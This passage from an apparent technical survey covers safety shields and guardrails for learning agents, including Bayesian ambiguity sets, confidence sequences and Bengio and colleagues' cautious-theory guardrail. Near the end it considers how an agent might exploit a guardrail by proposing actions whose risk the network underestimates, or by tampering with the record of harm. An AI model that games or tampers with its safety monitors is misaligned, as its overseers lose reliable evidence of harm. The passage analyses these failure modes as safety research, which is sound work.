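The update then adds n, the number of observed runs, to the strength of the prior. With a prior interval of [0, 1] and a strength of 10, the upper bound on the failure probability is 10/30, or 33%, after 20 runs without a failure, and 10/210, or 4.8%, after 200.

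If the prior's strength is fixed at a single value, the width of the interval depends only on the number of tries, so the interval is just as narrow when the data contradict the prior as when they confirm it. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) describes how to fix this by letting the strength vary over a range too. Suppose the prior interval is 0.4 to 0.6, the strength is between 5 and 10, and all ten tries lead to the same next state. The data conflict with the prior, and the posterior means range from 0.70 to 0.87. If only five of the ten tries had led there, the data would agree with the prior, and the means would span a narrower range, from 0.45 to 0.55.

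The rule printed in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* does not always widen the interval when the data conflict with the prior. It uses the larger strength when the data agree with the prior. If any next state's frequency falls below its lower bound, the rule uses the smaller strength for the lower bounds of all next states. If any frequency rises above its upper bound, it does the same for all the upper bounds. With two next states, a conflict for one is also a conflict for the other, so both bounds use the smaller strength. In the example, the interval becomes 0.80 to 0.87, which is narrower than the 0.45 to 0.55 that agreement would have given. Checking for conflict separately for each transition would restore the widening.

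A clean record can also conflict with the prior. The paper's default prior interval is 0.0001 to 0.9999, with a strength of 5 to 10. Processing 200 clean trials in one batch gives a frequency of zero, which is below 0.0001, so the record counts as a conflict and the upper bound is 2.4% instead of 4.8%. Brorholt and colleagues give the same rule and use these intervals by default in their online shield.

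### Reported results, including a changing environment

The paper compared linearly updating intervals with Hoeffding-based PAC intervals, point estimates and UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm with its own confidence bounds. The tasks were an aircraft encounter, a slippery grid, a chain of 30 states, a choice among 99 options and two versions of a betting game. The team repeated each experiment 100 times.

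Linearly updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy in every environment, although PAC intervals were about as fast on the chain and the grid. On the chain, bad early estimates led both methods to choose wrong actions, but both recovered within about 100 trajectories, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000. The comparison with PAC intervals is hard to interpret because of the error in the paper's printed formula for them.

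The team also checked whether the worst-case performance computed from the learned model was below the policy's true performance, as it should be. Point estimates often failed this check. The interval methods passed, with some exceptions.

In another test, the team swapped the chain's transition probabilities after 100 to 100,000 trajectories, which reversed the best action. They capped the prior strength to keep old data from outweighing new data. Only linearly updating intervals found the optimal policy both before and after the swap, and they adapted faster with a lower cap. The team left PAC intervals out of this test because the PAC guarantee assumes a fixed environment.

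With the limit in place, the intervals stop representing uncertainty. Suppose an action has two possible next states, the limit is 100 and each update brings 100 new tries. Every update halves the interval's width, so the interval soon shrinks to almost a single point. That point depends mostly on the last few hundred tries, and at a true probability of one half it fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. It is a good moving estimate, but the interval around it is too narrow to give the shield a margin for error.

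### Do the intervals contain the true probability?

Even without a limit on the strength, the intervals shrink too fast. With a prior interval of [0, 1] and a strength of 10, the interval after n tries runs from k/(n + 10) to (k + 10)/(n + 10). Its width, 10/(n + 10), shrinks like 1/n, whereas sampling error shrinks like 1/sqrt(n).

When q = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the interval contains q only if k is from 4,995 to 5,005. The standard deviation of k is 50, so this happens about 8.8% of the time. The paper's default prior excludes the two end values, which reduces coverage to 7.2%.

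| Tries | Width of the interval | Width needed for 95% coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 points | about 20 points | 73% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | about 6.2 points | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | about 2.0 points | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 points | about 0.6 points | 2.8% |

The intervals are not credible sets either. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains that the prior interval bounds the expected value of the unknown probability, not the probability itself. The same is true after updating. The interval shows how much the posterior mean depends on the choice of prior, and this dependence disappears much faster than the uncertainty about q. After 10,000 tries, the posterior for q has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point under any prior in the set, so it gives the interval a probability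 of only about 8%.

Rare failures are a more favourable case for a shield, at least at first. When no failures have been observed, the upper bound with a strength of 10 is more than three times the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound. If q is 1%, the upper bound is almost never too low after 1,000 tries. But it is too low about 17% of the time after 10,000 tries and 38% after 100,000, approaching 50% as the data grow.

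### What can be said for intervals without coverage

The intervals converge on the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every action. In the 1% example, when the upper bound is too low after 10,000 tries, it is usually too low by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An error that small changes the shield's decision only if the true risk is very close to theta. A worst-case calculation also shifts every transition probability in the harmful direction at once, while sampling errors partly cancel. This may be why the paper's performance estimates were mostly cautious even though individual intervals often miss the true probability.

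A policy can also be good without an accurate statement of confidence, since only the ranking of actions has to be right. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) therefore separate finding a policy from certifying it. They state that linearly updating intervals aren't guaranteed to contain the true model, and they use them, along with other methods, only to find a policy. (Their stated prior strength of zero would reduce each interval to the observed frequency.) They then certify the policy on separate environments, using confidence intervals.

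In a drone task, the best policy had a certified probability of at least 71% of reaching the target without crashing. With 99% confidence, the policy would fall below that probability in at most 2.7% of new environments from the same distribution. In a test on 1,000 new environments, it fell below 71% in 0.3% of them.

If a shield is finished before deployment, a designer can build it from any intervals and then certify the shielded agent on fresh data. This later check isn't available during learning, because the shield is already using the intervals to allow or block the agent's next action. A shield that relies on linearly updating intervals during learning starts cautiously and its estimates improve with data, but it comes with no stated probability that its limit on risk holds.

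## How large must a Bayesian ambiguity set be?

A shield that plans for the worst model in a credible set blocks harmless actions if the set is too large, so the designer wants the smallest set that still supports the stated posterior probability. Most work on this question is about offline reinforcement learning, where the aim is a high guaranteed reward, but much of it also applies to safety.

### The percentile criterion

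Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, introduced the objective that this work tries to reach. Let R(π, P) be the expected total reward of policy π under model P. The percentile criterion asks for the policy with the largest y that satisfies:

P( R(π, P) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − delta

The probability is over the posterior, with the data D held fixed. With delta at 5%, the policy earns at least y with 95% posterior probability. If the reward is defined as the probability of avoiding a violation, this guarantee is the quantile rule for risk.

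The criterion doesn't measure how badly a policy performs in the remaining 5% of environments, a shortcoming listed in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A policy that is slightly too risky in those environments scores the same as one that is deadly.

Optimising the criterion exactly is NP-hard, because quantiles don't combine from one step to the next as averages do. Suppose a robot must cross two ledges, and each independently has a 4% posterior probability of being certain to collapse and is otherwise certain to hold. The 95% quantile of the risk is zero for either ledge alone. But the probability that at least one will collapse is 7.84%, so the 95% quantile for the whole trip is a risk of 100%. More generally, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that, under mild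 conditions, an exact step-by-step recursion is possible only if the objective is the worst case, the best case or the average.

### A credible region for every action

The usual substitute is a robust MDP, which gives a lower bound on the percentile criterion. With S states and A actions, Petrik and Russell build the ambiguity set as follows:

1. For each state and action, draw many transition vectors from the posterior and average them to get a centre.
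2. Compute the L1 distance of each draw from the centre and sort the distances.
3. Set the radius so that only a share delta/(S · A) of the draws lies outside it.
4. Solve the robust MDP whose ambiguity set consists of these regions.

By the union bound, the posterior probability that every region contains its true transition vector is at least 1 − delta. The worst-case return is then a valid lower bound for every policy at once.

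Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) warn in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that the union bound makes this approach impractical for large models. The difficulty comes from requiring every region to hold at the same time, rather than from slack in the bound itself. If the posteriors for different actions are independent, an exact calculation raises the error allowed per region only from 0.05/(S · A) to about 0.0513/(S · A).

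The size of the improvement over Hoeffding sets depends on the prior. Petrik and Russell found only a slight improvement with an uninformative prior in RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which a swimmer moves against a current. They found a much larger improvement in an inventory problem with an informative prior.

### Only one direction matters

A credible region gives a guarantee for every policy and every value function, which is more than the designer needs. The recursion depends on a transition vector p only through the sum of p(s′) · v(s′) over next states s′, where v(s′) is the value of s′. Petrik and Russell prove that the final bound is safe if, for each state and action, the worst case of this sum is no better than its true value. This needs to hold only for the robust MDP's final value function v, so a quantile of the sum is enough.

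For a Gaussian posterior with 10 free dimensions (11 possible next states), a 95% region around the mean has a radius of 4.28 standard deviations, but a one-sided 95% bound in a single direction lies only 1.645 standard deviations from the mean. Lobo, Zick and colleagues prove in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that with enough data, every credible region is too large in some direction by at least the ratio of these two distances. The ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of next states.

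The union bound makes the saving smaller. With 1,600 state-action pairs and a total delta of 5%, the two distances become 6.20 and 4.00 standard deviations.

Lobo and colleagues give an example with three outcomes and a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior. If the third outcome is a fall, the posterior mean probability of a fall is 4.8%. Their 80% credible region has an L1 radius of 0.277, so an adversary can raise that probability to 18.6%. But the posterior for the probability of a fall alone is Beta(1, 20), whose 80% quantile is 7.7%. Most of the region's size comes from uncertainty about how the two harmless outcomes split the remaining probability, which doesn't affect the one-step risk.

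The original example has rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1 instead of a fall. The paper reports guaranteed returns of 0.025 for the region and 0.17 for the quantile. The exact quantile is 0.153, so the reported 0.17 is slightly too high, which can happen when a program estimates a quantile from a limited number of draws.

### Sets built around value functions

Petrik and Russell's second method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), uses this slack. For a value function v, let g be the level that the sum of p(s′) · v(s′) meets or exceeds with posterior probability 1 − delta/(S · A). An ambiguity set gives a safe bound for v exactly when it contains at least one model whose sum is no greater than g. For a single value function, the set can therefore shrink to one suitably pessimistic model for each action, and it doesn't have to contain the true model.

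The set and v depend on each other, so RSVF starts with a guess at v and builds the smallest L1 balls that are safe for that guess. It then solves the robust MDP, which produces a new value function. If the balls are also safe for the new function, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the function to its list of value functions, rebuilds the balls to be safe for all of them, and repeats. The loop may never end, in which case the program can fall back on credible regions. If it does end, then with posterior probability 1 − delta the final policy's true return is at least the computed return.

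One test used a single transition with five possible next states, fixed state values and a stated error of 5%. Hoeffding sets and credible regions gave an unsafe bound 0% of the time, while RSVF did so 5% of the time, the full amount allowed. This 5% result only confirms the calculation, because the test drew the true model from the prior. In RiverSwim and a model of population growth, RSVF gave tighter bounds than credible regions, but its error rate was also 0%, so it was still too cautious.

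### Changing the shape of the set

Russel and colleagues keep the credible region but change its shape. Their weighted L1 set contains every p that satisfies:

sum over s′ of w(s′) · |p(s′) − centre(s′)| ≤ psi

A large weight on a next state makes it expensive for the adversary to move probability into or out of that state. The method sets each weight in proportion to |v(s′) − λ|, where λ is a reference value. For L-infinity sets, which limit the largest weighted deviation instead of the sum, it uses the cube root of that distance. (Behzadian and colleagues print the two formulas the other way round, but the duality argument in both papers supports the 2019 version.)

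Behzadian and colleagues explain why a set's shape matters more than its volume. They define the span of a set as the largest difference in expected next-state value between any two of its models, and they prove that the loss relative to the best percentile policy is at most the largest span times 1/(1 − γ), for discount factor γ. Their algorithm solves the mean model to get approximate values, uses these to compute the weights, and then recomputes the radius, because reweighting can reduce the posterior probability that the set contains.

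Russel and colleagues measured guaranteed returns at 95% confidence with 100 samples per state-action pair. These are their results for L1 sets:

| Task | Hoeffding | Weighted Hoeffding | Credible region | Weighted credible region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 490 | 655 | 2,278 | 21,591 |
| Population growth | −110,656 | −89,607 | −107,348 | −7,552 |
| Inventory | 184 | 233 | 295 | 419 |
| Cart-pole | 3.5 | 24.7 | 23.9 | 26.4 |

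Behzadian and colleagues measured how far guaranteed returns fell short of the best return under the mean model on five tasks. Optimised weights reduced this shortfall by a factor of 2.8 on average for Bayesian sets and 1.6 for frequentist ones. In the population growth task, the unweighted credible region hardly improved on the Hoeffding set, so the weights account for nearly all of the gain there.

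These gains may not carry over automatically to a shield. Suppose every next state has a value of 0 (safe) or 1 (bad). If λ is halfway between the smallest and largest values, which is the best choice for an unweighted L1 set, every next state gets the same weight and the L1 set doesn't change. An L-infinity set centred on the median value does better. In the example with the fall, it puts all the weight on the fall and lowers the worst-case probability from 18.6% to about 9.2%. This is still above the 7.7% quantile because the set also limits how far the probability can drop below its mean, which doesn't improve safety.

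### Dropping the set

Lobo and colleagues take the last step and use no explicit set. Their recursion applies the quantile, which finance calls value at risk (VaR), directly to each action:

v(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of the alpha-quantile of [ sum over s′ of P(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)) ]

Here r is the reward and P is a random draw from the posterior for that state and action. In practice, the program computes the sum for every posterior draw, takes the quantile and repeats until v converges. If alpha is delta/S, then for any one deterministic policy, the computed values are lower bounds on the true values in all states simultaneously, with posterior probability at least 1 − delta. This guarantee applies to the policy that the algorithm selects, since the data determine that policy. Unlike the guarantee for a credible region, it doesn't cover all policies simultaneously.

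The team evaluated each policy on fresh models from the posterior and recorded the return it reached in 95% of them:

| Task | Hoeffding | Credible region, L1 | Weighted credible region, L1 | VaR recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 51.5 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| Inventory | 0 | 369.7 | 454.1 | 458.0 |
| Population, small | −8,648 | −5,615 | −5,290 | −3,102 |
| Population | −9,127 | −6,013 | −5,408 | −4,577 |

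The difference between the last two columns is large in the population tasks but negligible in RiverSwim, where the VaR result has a margin of about ±5. A soft-robust method, which gives more weight to average performance and has no such guarantee, did slightly better on inventory, with 460.6. Because the test models came from the posterior, these figures don't measure performance when the prior is wrong.

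Small values of alpha make the required quantile hard to estimate from posterior draws. With 1,600 state-action pairs and a total delta of 5%, only about one draw in 32,000 falls beyond that quantile. Petrik and Russell's 1,000 draws per pair were reasonable for their small models but would be far too few here.

A Gaussian approximation, which Lobo and colleagues also test, avoids the sampling but can dangerously underestimate the probability of rare failures. After 200 trials without a failure and with a uniform prior, it gives an upper bound of about 2.5% on the failure probability for this alpha, whereas the exact posterior quantile is 5.0%.

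*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses a quantile recursion during learning. The method starts with a low, pessimistic quantile and raises it as data accumulate, especially for state-action pairs that the agent has rarely visited. This encourages exploration, and the paper proves that the agent's total loss of reward grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. In a shield, raising the quantile this way would weaken protection where the data are thinnest. The paper distinguishes its method from safe exploration.

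### What a shield has to cover

All of these methods maximise return, so applying them to violations is an inference from their theorems. For a shield that looks H steps ahead, the recursion would be:

U(h, s, a) = the (1 − alpha)-quantile of [ sum over s′ of P(s′) · U(h − 1, s′) ]

U(h, s) = the smallest U(h, s, a) over all actions a

As before, U is 1 in a bad state and, with no steps left, 0 in every other state. Once the data are fixed, each U(h − 1, ·) is a fixed list of numbers, so the posterior quantile is a valid bound for it. If all these bounds hold, the true risk of taking action a and then following the actions with the smallest U is at most U(h, s, a). There are S · A · H bounds, so alpha must be delta/(S · A · H). The delta/S used in the VaR recursion would be too large, because it covers only one action per state and a shield needs a bound for every action.

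The extra factor H appears because each number of remaining steps has its own value function. With 1,600 pairs and ten steps, it raises the Gaussian distance only slightly, from 4.00 to 4.52 standard deviations, still well below the 6.20 for a full credible region.

This is enough for a memoryless shield, which compares U(H, s, a) with theta at each decision. The shield evaluates only these H lists of numbers, and the bounds cover every action it might permit. Like other thresholds on single decisions, theta doesn't cap the total risk of a run. To bound the total risk of a particular trained policy, a designer has to run the recursion again, because that policy has a different value function.

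Reusing the old set for a new value function can fail. In the example with the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, a set containing a single model with a 7.7% chance of a fall is enough to bound the one-step risk at 80% confidence. Suppose that model makes the other two outcomes equally likely, and the designer then learns that the first outcome leads to a fall half the time. The model now gives a total risk of 30.8%, but the posterior probability that the true risk is higher is about 35%, above the intended 20%. The set had no margin for error in the first outcome's probability because that outcome had seemed harmless.

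This problem can arise within a single run if the shield carries a violation budget, because each new list of budgets for the next states is a new direction in which to bound the transition vector.

The shield can avoid the difficulty by giving every next state s′ a budget of v(s′) plus the same surplus, B − q, capped at 100%. Here B is the current budget, v(s′) is the limit of U as the horizon grows, computed with alpha at delta/(S · A), and q is the resulting quantile for the chosen action. Adding a constant to every next state raises the expected budget by that constant under every model, and the cap can only lower it. The bound for v therefore covers all the budgets the rule can produce. In the earlier ledge example, the surplus would be 1.15 percentage points instead of 1.18, a negligible loss.

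If the agent can divide the surplus freely, for instance by giving all of it to one promising next state, the bound for v is no longer enough. The designer can list in advance K permitted ways to divide the surplus, each producing a fixed list of budgets, and divide alpha by K. If the agent's choice is unrestricted, the shield needs a set that is safe in every relevant direction, such as a full credible region.

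### Why the shortcut is Bayesian

The quantile argument works because the posterior takes the data as given, so the value function is fixed and only the model is random. Under a frequentist guarantee the data are random, so the value function varies with the estimates. If an action can recur within a run, the same lucky sample can distort both the estimate of its transition vector and the direction in which the program bounds it. An interval that is valid for a direction chosen in advance may then miss the true value too often.

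Behzadian and colleagues therefore require frequentist weights to come from different data than the radius. For the same reason, Hashimoto and colleagues needed a separate data set for each step of their recursion. One-step risk is an exception, because the bad states are known before any data arrive and the program can bound their total probability directly. For longer horizons, a frequentist designer must either split the data or accept a larger set that covers every direction.

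## Can a posterior be turned into a guarantee that holds in every environment?

A designer can turn a posterior into a confidence set by changing the rule for which models to keep. Instead of keeping enough models to hold 95% of the posterior probability, as a credible set does, the program compares each model's posterior density with its own prior density. It keeps every model that satisfies:

posterior density ≥ delta × prior density

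With delta at 5%, the program drops a model only when the data have cut its density to less than a twentieth of its starting value. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* that the sets of models kept this way form a confidence sequence, which means that whatever the true model is, the probability that the program ever drops it is at most delta. This holds even if the prior is badly wrong, as long as the designer chooses it before seeing the data and gives every model a positive density, and the true model is one of the candidates.

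### Why the true model stays in the set

Let p(y) be the true probability that the next outcome is y. Let m(y) be the posterior's prediction for y, which is the average of all the models' predictions, weighted by the posterior. By Bayes' rule, seeing y multiplies the true model's posterior density by p(y)/m(y). Let R be the true model's prior density divided by its posterior density. R starts at 1, and seeing y multiplies it by m(y)/p(y). The expected multiplier is:

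sum over y of p(y) · m(y)/p(y) = sum over y of m(y) = 1

R is therefore a martingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/delta is at most delta. (If the true model gives some outcomes zero probability, the sum can be less than 1, which only makes an error less likely.) R is also the wealth of the gambler who bets against the true model, if she spreads her stake according to the prior instead of evenly.

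The expected multiplier is 1 for every action, so the agent can use past data in any way to choose its next action or decide when to stop. Its policy and stopping rule also cancel in Bayes' rule, so neither affects the posterior. Kirschner and colleagues' version of the theorem therefore has no condition on how the agent chooses actions.

The set is also a credible set. Every dropped model has a posterior density below delta times its prior density, so together the dropped models have less than delta of the posterior probability. A shield that plans for the worst model in the set therefore satisfies both the frequentist and the Bayesian guarantee with the same delta. However, the set is wider than a Bayesian would need. With a uniform prior and 200 clean trials, it contains about 99.98% of the posterior probability, far more than the 95% a Bayesian would ask for.

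### What the prior changes

For a failure probability q with a Beta(1, b) prior and n clean trials, the rule keeps every q that satisfies:

(1 − q)^n ≥ delta · b/(b + n)

After 200 clean trials, the upper bound is 2.0% with the Beta(1, 99) prior and 4.1% with a uniform prior, the same as for the evenly spread stake. The next table adds a Beta(1, 9999) prior, which would suit a designer who is almost sure that q is around 0.01%. It also shows the bounds after ten failures in 200 trials, a typical result if q is 5%.

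| Prior | Credible bound, no failures | Ratio bound, no failures | Credible bound, 10 failures | Ratio bound, 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.48% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1.00% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 12.2% |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.03% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 30% |

In the last row, the agent has failed once in every twenty trials, yet the credible bound is 0.17%. The ratio bound is 30%, which is too wide to be very useful but is not wrong. After 200 trials without a failure, no prior, however optimistic, can bring the ratio bound below 1.49%, the one-look Clopper-Pearson bound, because the average probability of the data under the prior can't exceed 1.

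When the true q is 1.2%, 16.4% of runs start with enough clean trials to bring the credible bound from the Beta(1, 99) prior below q. With no failures, the ratio bound takes 379 trials to fall below q, and about 1% of runs start with that many clean trials. The ratio bound can also fall below q after one or more failures, but the total probability of this error can't exceed 5%, however long the run.

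Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a uniform prior to anyone with no idea of the truth. They report that a prior with almost no weight on the truth still gives a well-behaved set, though a wider one. Their examples draw from a finite population, such as an urn of 1,000 balls, where the set must shrink to a single value by the last draw. A shield has no last draw, so a confident but wrong prior can do more harm, as the 30% bound shows.

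A shield also depends on many learned probabilities. In an MDP with 1,600 state-action pairs, the designer can compute a ratio set for each pair and give each set an error probability of delta/1,600. After 200 trials of a pair without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability is 7.5% with a uniform prior and 5.6% with the Beta(1, 99) prior. A single ratio for the whole MDP would also give a valid set, but that set could include a model that fits the data very badly at one pair if it fits well everywhere else. If all 1,600 pairs had uniform priors and 200 trials without a failure, the set would allow any one of them a failure probability of practically 100%.

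### Approximate posteriors

Outside simple models, programs can rarely compute the posterior exactly. Kirschner and colleagues start from an equivalent form of the rule:

probability of the data under the model ≥ delta × average probability of the data under the prior

The average on the right, called the marginal likelihood, is hard to compute. Variational inference, a standard approximation method, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution and gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. This bound is the average log-probability of the data under the simpler distribution, minus a penalty for that distribution's distance from the prior. If the program uses the bound in the rule, the threshold falls and the set can only grow, so a poor approximation makes the set wider but does not reduce its coverage.

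For example, suppose the prior is uniform and the program approximates the posterior after 200 clean trials by a uniform distribution between 0 and 1%. If the designer uses the lower bound on the marginal likelihood, the upper bound on q rises only from 4.1% to 4.2%. If the program instead divided the approximate posterior density by the prior density, it would exclude every q above 1%. When the true q is 1.2%, all 200 trials are clean 8.9% of the time, so the program would exclude the true q more often than the 5% that the guarantee allows.

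Sampling also works. Before each outcome, the program draws some models from the current posterior and averages their predictions. It then evaluates the averaged prediction at the outcome that occurred, and the product of these values over all outcomes replaces the marginal likelihood. The coverage holds for any number of samples, as long as the program draws them before it sees the outcome. Unlucky samples make the predictions poor and the set wide.

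The second form of the rule can also recover from a prior that excludes the truth. A designer who is certain that q is at most 1% might use a uniform prior between 0 and 1%. If the rule still considers every q between 0 and 1, the upper bound after 200 clean trials is 1.9%, well above the prior's limit.

### When no model is right

It is harder to correct for a class of models that doesn't contain the truth. Kirschner and colleagues give two cases in which the class need not contain it. In the first, measurements are noisy, and the program can treat the noise as Gaussian even when it isn't, as long as some model in the class gives the correct average and the noise is sub-Gaussian. Sub-Gaussian means that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian with a known spread. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (Neiswanger and Ramdas, 2020)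 applies the ratio to unknown functions, again allowing an unreliable prior but requiring a correct model of the noise.

The second case is a convex class, which means that any mixture of models in the class also belongs to it. If the truth lies outside such a class, the confidence sequence covers the model closest to the truth, provided a closest model exists. (Closeness here is Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another.)

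This is little help to a shield. Suppose the designer removes every q above 1% from the class, and the true q is 5%. The closest remaining model is q = 1%, and the sets will probably contain it at all times. But they can't contain anything higher, so the shield underestimates the risk by a factor of at least five however long it learns. The set gives the designer no sign of this error. The rule compares the models only with one another, and some model always has a posterior density at least as high as its prior density, so the set is never empty.

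### Trusting the most pessimistic theory

Bengio and colleagues use the same martingale for their guardrail, which judges each action by a cautious theory from a countable list. Let w be the prior probability of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − delta, its posterior probability never falls below delta · w. The bound on harm takes three more steps:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep a theory if its posterior probability is at least alpha times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
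2. The combined probability is at most 1, so every theory with a posterior probability of at least alpha passes. If the designer sets alpha below delta · w, the true theory is in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − delta.
3. For each proposed action, find the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. Whenever the set contains the true theory, this maximum is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

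The bound holds for all steps and all proposed actions simultaneously. In general, the lower bound on the true theory's posterior can't be much higher. Bengio and colleagues show this with an example of two theories that disagree only about the first observation. One possible first observation has probability delta under the true theory and probability 1 under its rival. If it occurs and w is small, the true theory's posterior drops to about delta · w, and no later data can raise it because the theories agree about everything afterwards.

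The result for independent data from a fixed distribution uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, any theory that predicts less harm has a smaller product than the true theory, so the chosen theory predicts at least the true risk. But nobody knows in advance how long that takes, and a shielded agent's data aren't independent.

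Unlike the ratio rule, the alpha rule requires the designer to know how small w might be, but it always keeps a finite number of theories. With an infinite list, the ratio rule may keep infinitely many, including far-fetched ones that the data have never tested.

An earlier agent works on a similar principle. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let it keep the most probable world models until they hold a share beta of the posterior. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. The designer doesn't have to define harm. Take any event E that has never happened, and imagine a model that matches the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No data can separate the two before E happens, so the imagined model's posterior stays at a constant multiple c of the true model's. While it is in the set,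 any policy that brings about E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids E or hands the decision to a mentor, who might be a human. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most:

(1 − beta)/(c · w)

If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, an error of 5% requires a beta of at least 99.99995%. For a set that holds 95% of the posterior, the formula gives a number far above 1, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero, but they give no bound on how long either takes.

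### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a bandit, a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten arms has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten bits determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Each reward also includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a limit of about 4.1, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

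There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, each of which is a theory, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over them. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. Each guardrail blocks arms whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a threshold C, and if it blocks every arm, the episode ends. The team ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
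|---|---|---|
| True theory | Exact probability | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 10% |
| Posterior mean | Average over all theories | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C |
| Alpha rule | Highest among the theories kept | Few deaths and little reward at low alpha, frequent deaths at high alpha |
| Rule for independent data | Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | As cautious as the alpha rule at low alpha |

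Even the guardrail with the true theory let many agents die at C = 10%, because the threshold applies to each step. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times in a row would die in about 93% of episodes.

Each theory has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the alpha rule requires an alpha below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, to keep the error to at most 5%. When alpha is above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues found that the guardrail rejected almost every action when alpha was close to zero, even at larger values of C.

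At any alpha low enough for the theorem to give a nontrivial bound, all 1,024 theories pass before the first observation, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. With C at 10%, the guardrail then permits only arms with at most two features. In about 57% of episodes, every arm has more than two, so the episode ends before the agent acts.

At high alpha the guardrail rarely intervened, and deaths were frequent. At middle values of alpha, it performed much like the posterior mean, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. The team also checked the harm estimates for an agent that chose arms at random with no guardrail, and found that a high alpha usually gave too low an estimate for arms with a true explosion probability of 50%.

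The test shows the downside of the worst-case rule but little of its benefit, because the simulation favoured the posterior mean by drawing each hidden list from the agent's own prior.

### Objections and replies

All of these results require the true theory to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues describe what can happen when it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The posterior swings back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each theory in turn. One reply is that, for independent data, the theories closest to the truth can stand in for it. For a shield, this substitution has the same weakness as Kirschner and colleagues' convex classes.

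The other reply is to make the list of models enormous. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class that includes every computable model of the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the research organisation LawZero, assumes that the class contains at least one correct causal model. It argues that natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model.

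A longer list leaves less prior probability for each theory. In the bandit, each extra hidden bit halves w. With 100 bits, alpha would have to be below about 4 × 10^−32, and the guardrail would take into account almost any theory that the data hadn't decisively refuted. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent can first watch its mentor for a long time and then use the resulting posterior as its new prior, in which the true model may have a large weight. This is plausible if the mentor's actions are informative. However, the designer can see which models have a high weight but not whether the true one is among them, so the value of w remains an assumption.

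Computation is a further obstacle. Cohen and Hutter admit that their agent is tractable only for very simple classes of models. Bengio and colleagues write that finding the theories that pass the alpha rule is much harder than approximating the posterior. They propose training neural networks to do both, and list correcting the networks' errors as an open problem. The agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. The guarantee for Kirschner and colleagues' lower bound still holds under approximation, but the program must be able to compute the probability of the data under each candidate model.

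The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records it. They agree as long as the recording works, so the data can't be used to tell them apart. If alpha is low enough, both theories probably stay in the set until the recording first fails. The guardrail can therefore block the first tampering attempt if the first theory counts tampering as harm. After a successful attempt, the data come from the corrupted record, and the posterior of the first theory tends to fall, perhaps sharply.

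The LawZero follow-up instead describes a predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true, and a guardrail that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. The main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The paper argues that both are small because dangerous errors would have to be coordinated across many questions, and because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

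However, the theorem measures harm under the posterior, not the true distribution. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and more refusals when the approximation is poor, but they leave open whether the data are sufficient for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. If a predictor underestimates the risk on a ledge because the first 200 crossings happened to go well, the error comes from too little data, and the theorem does not cover it.

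## What do Gaussian process shields assume?

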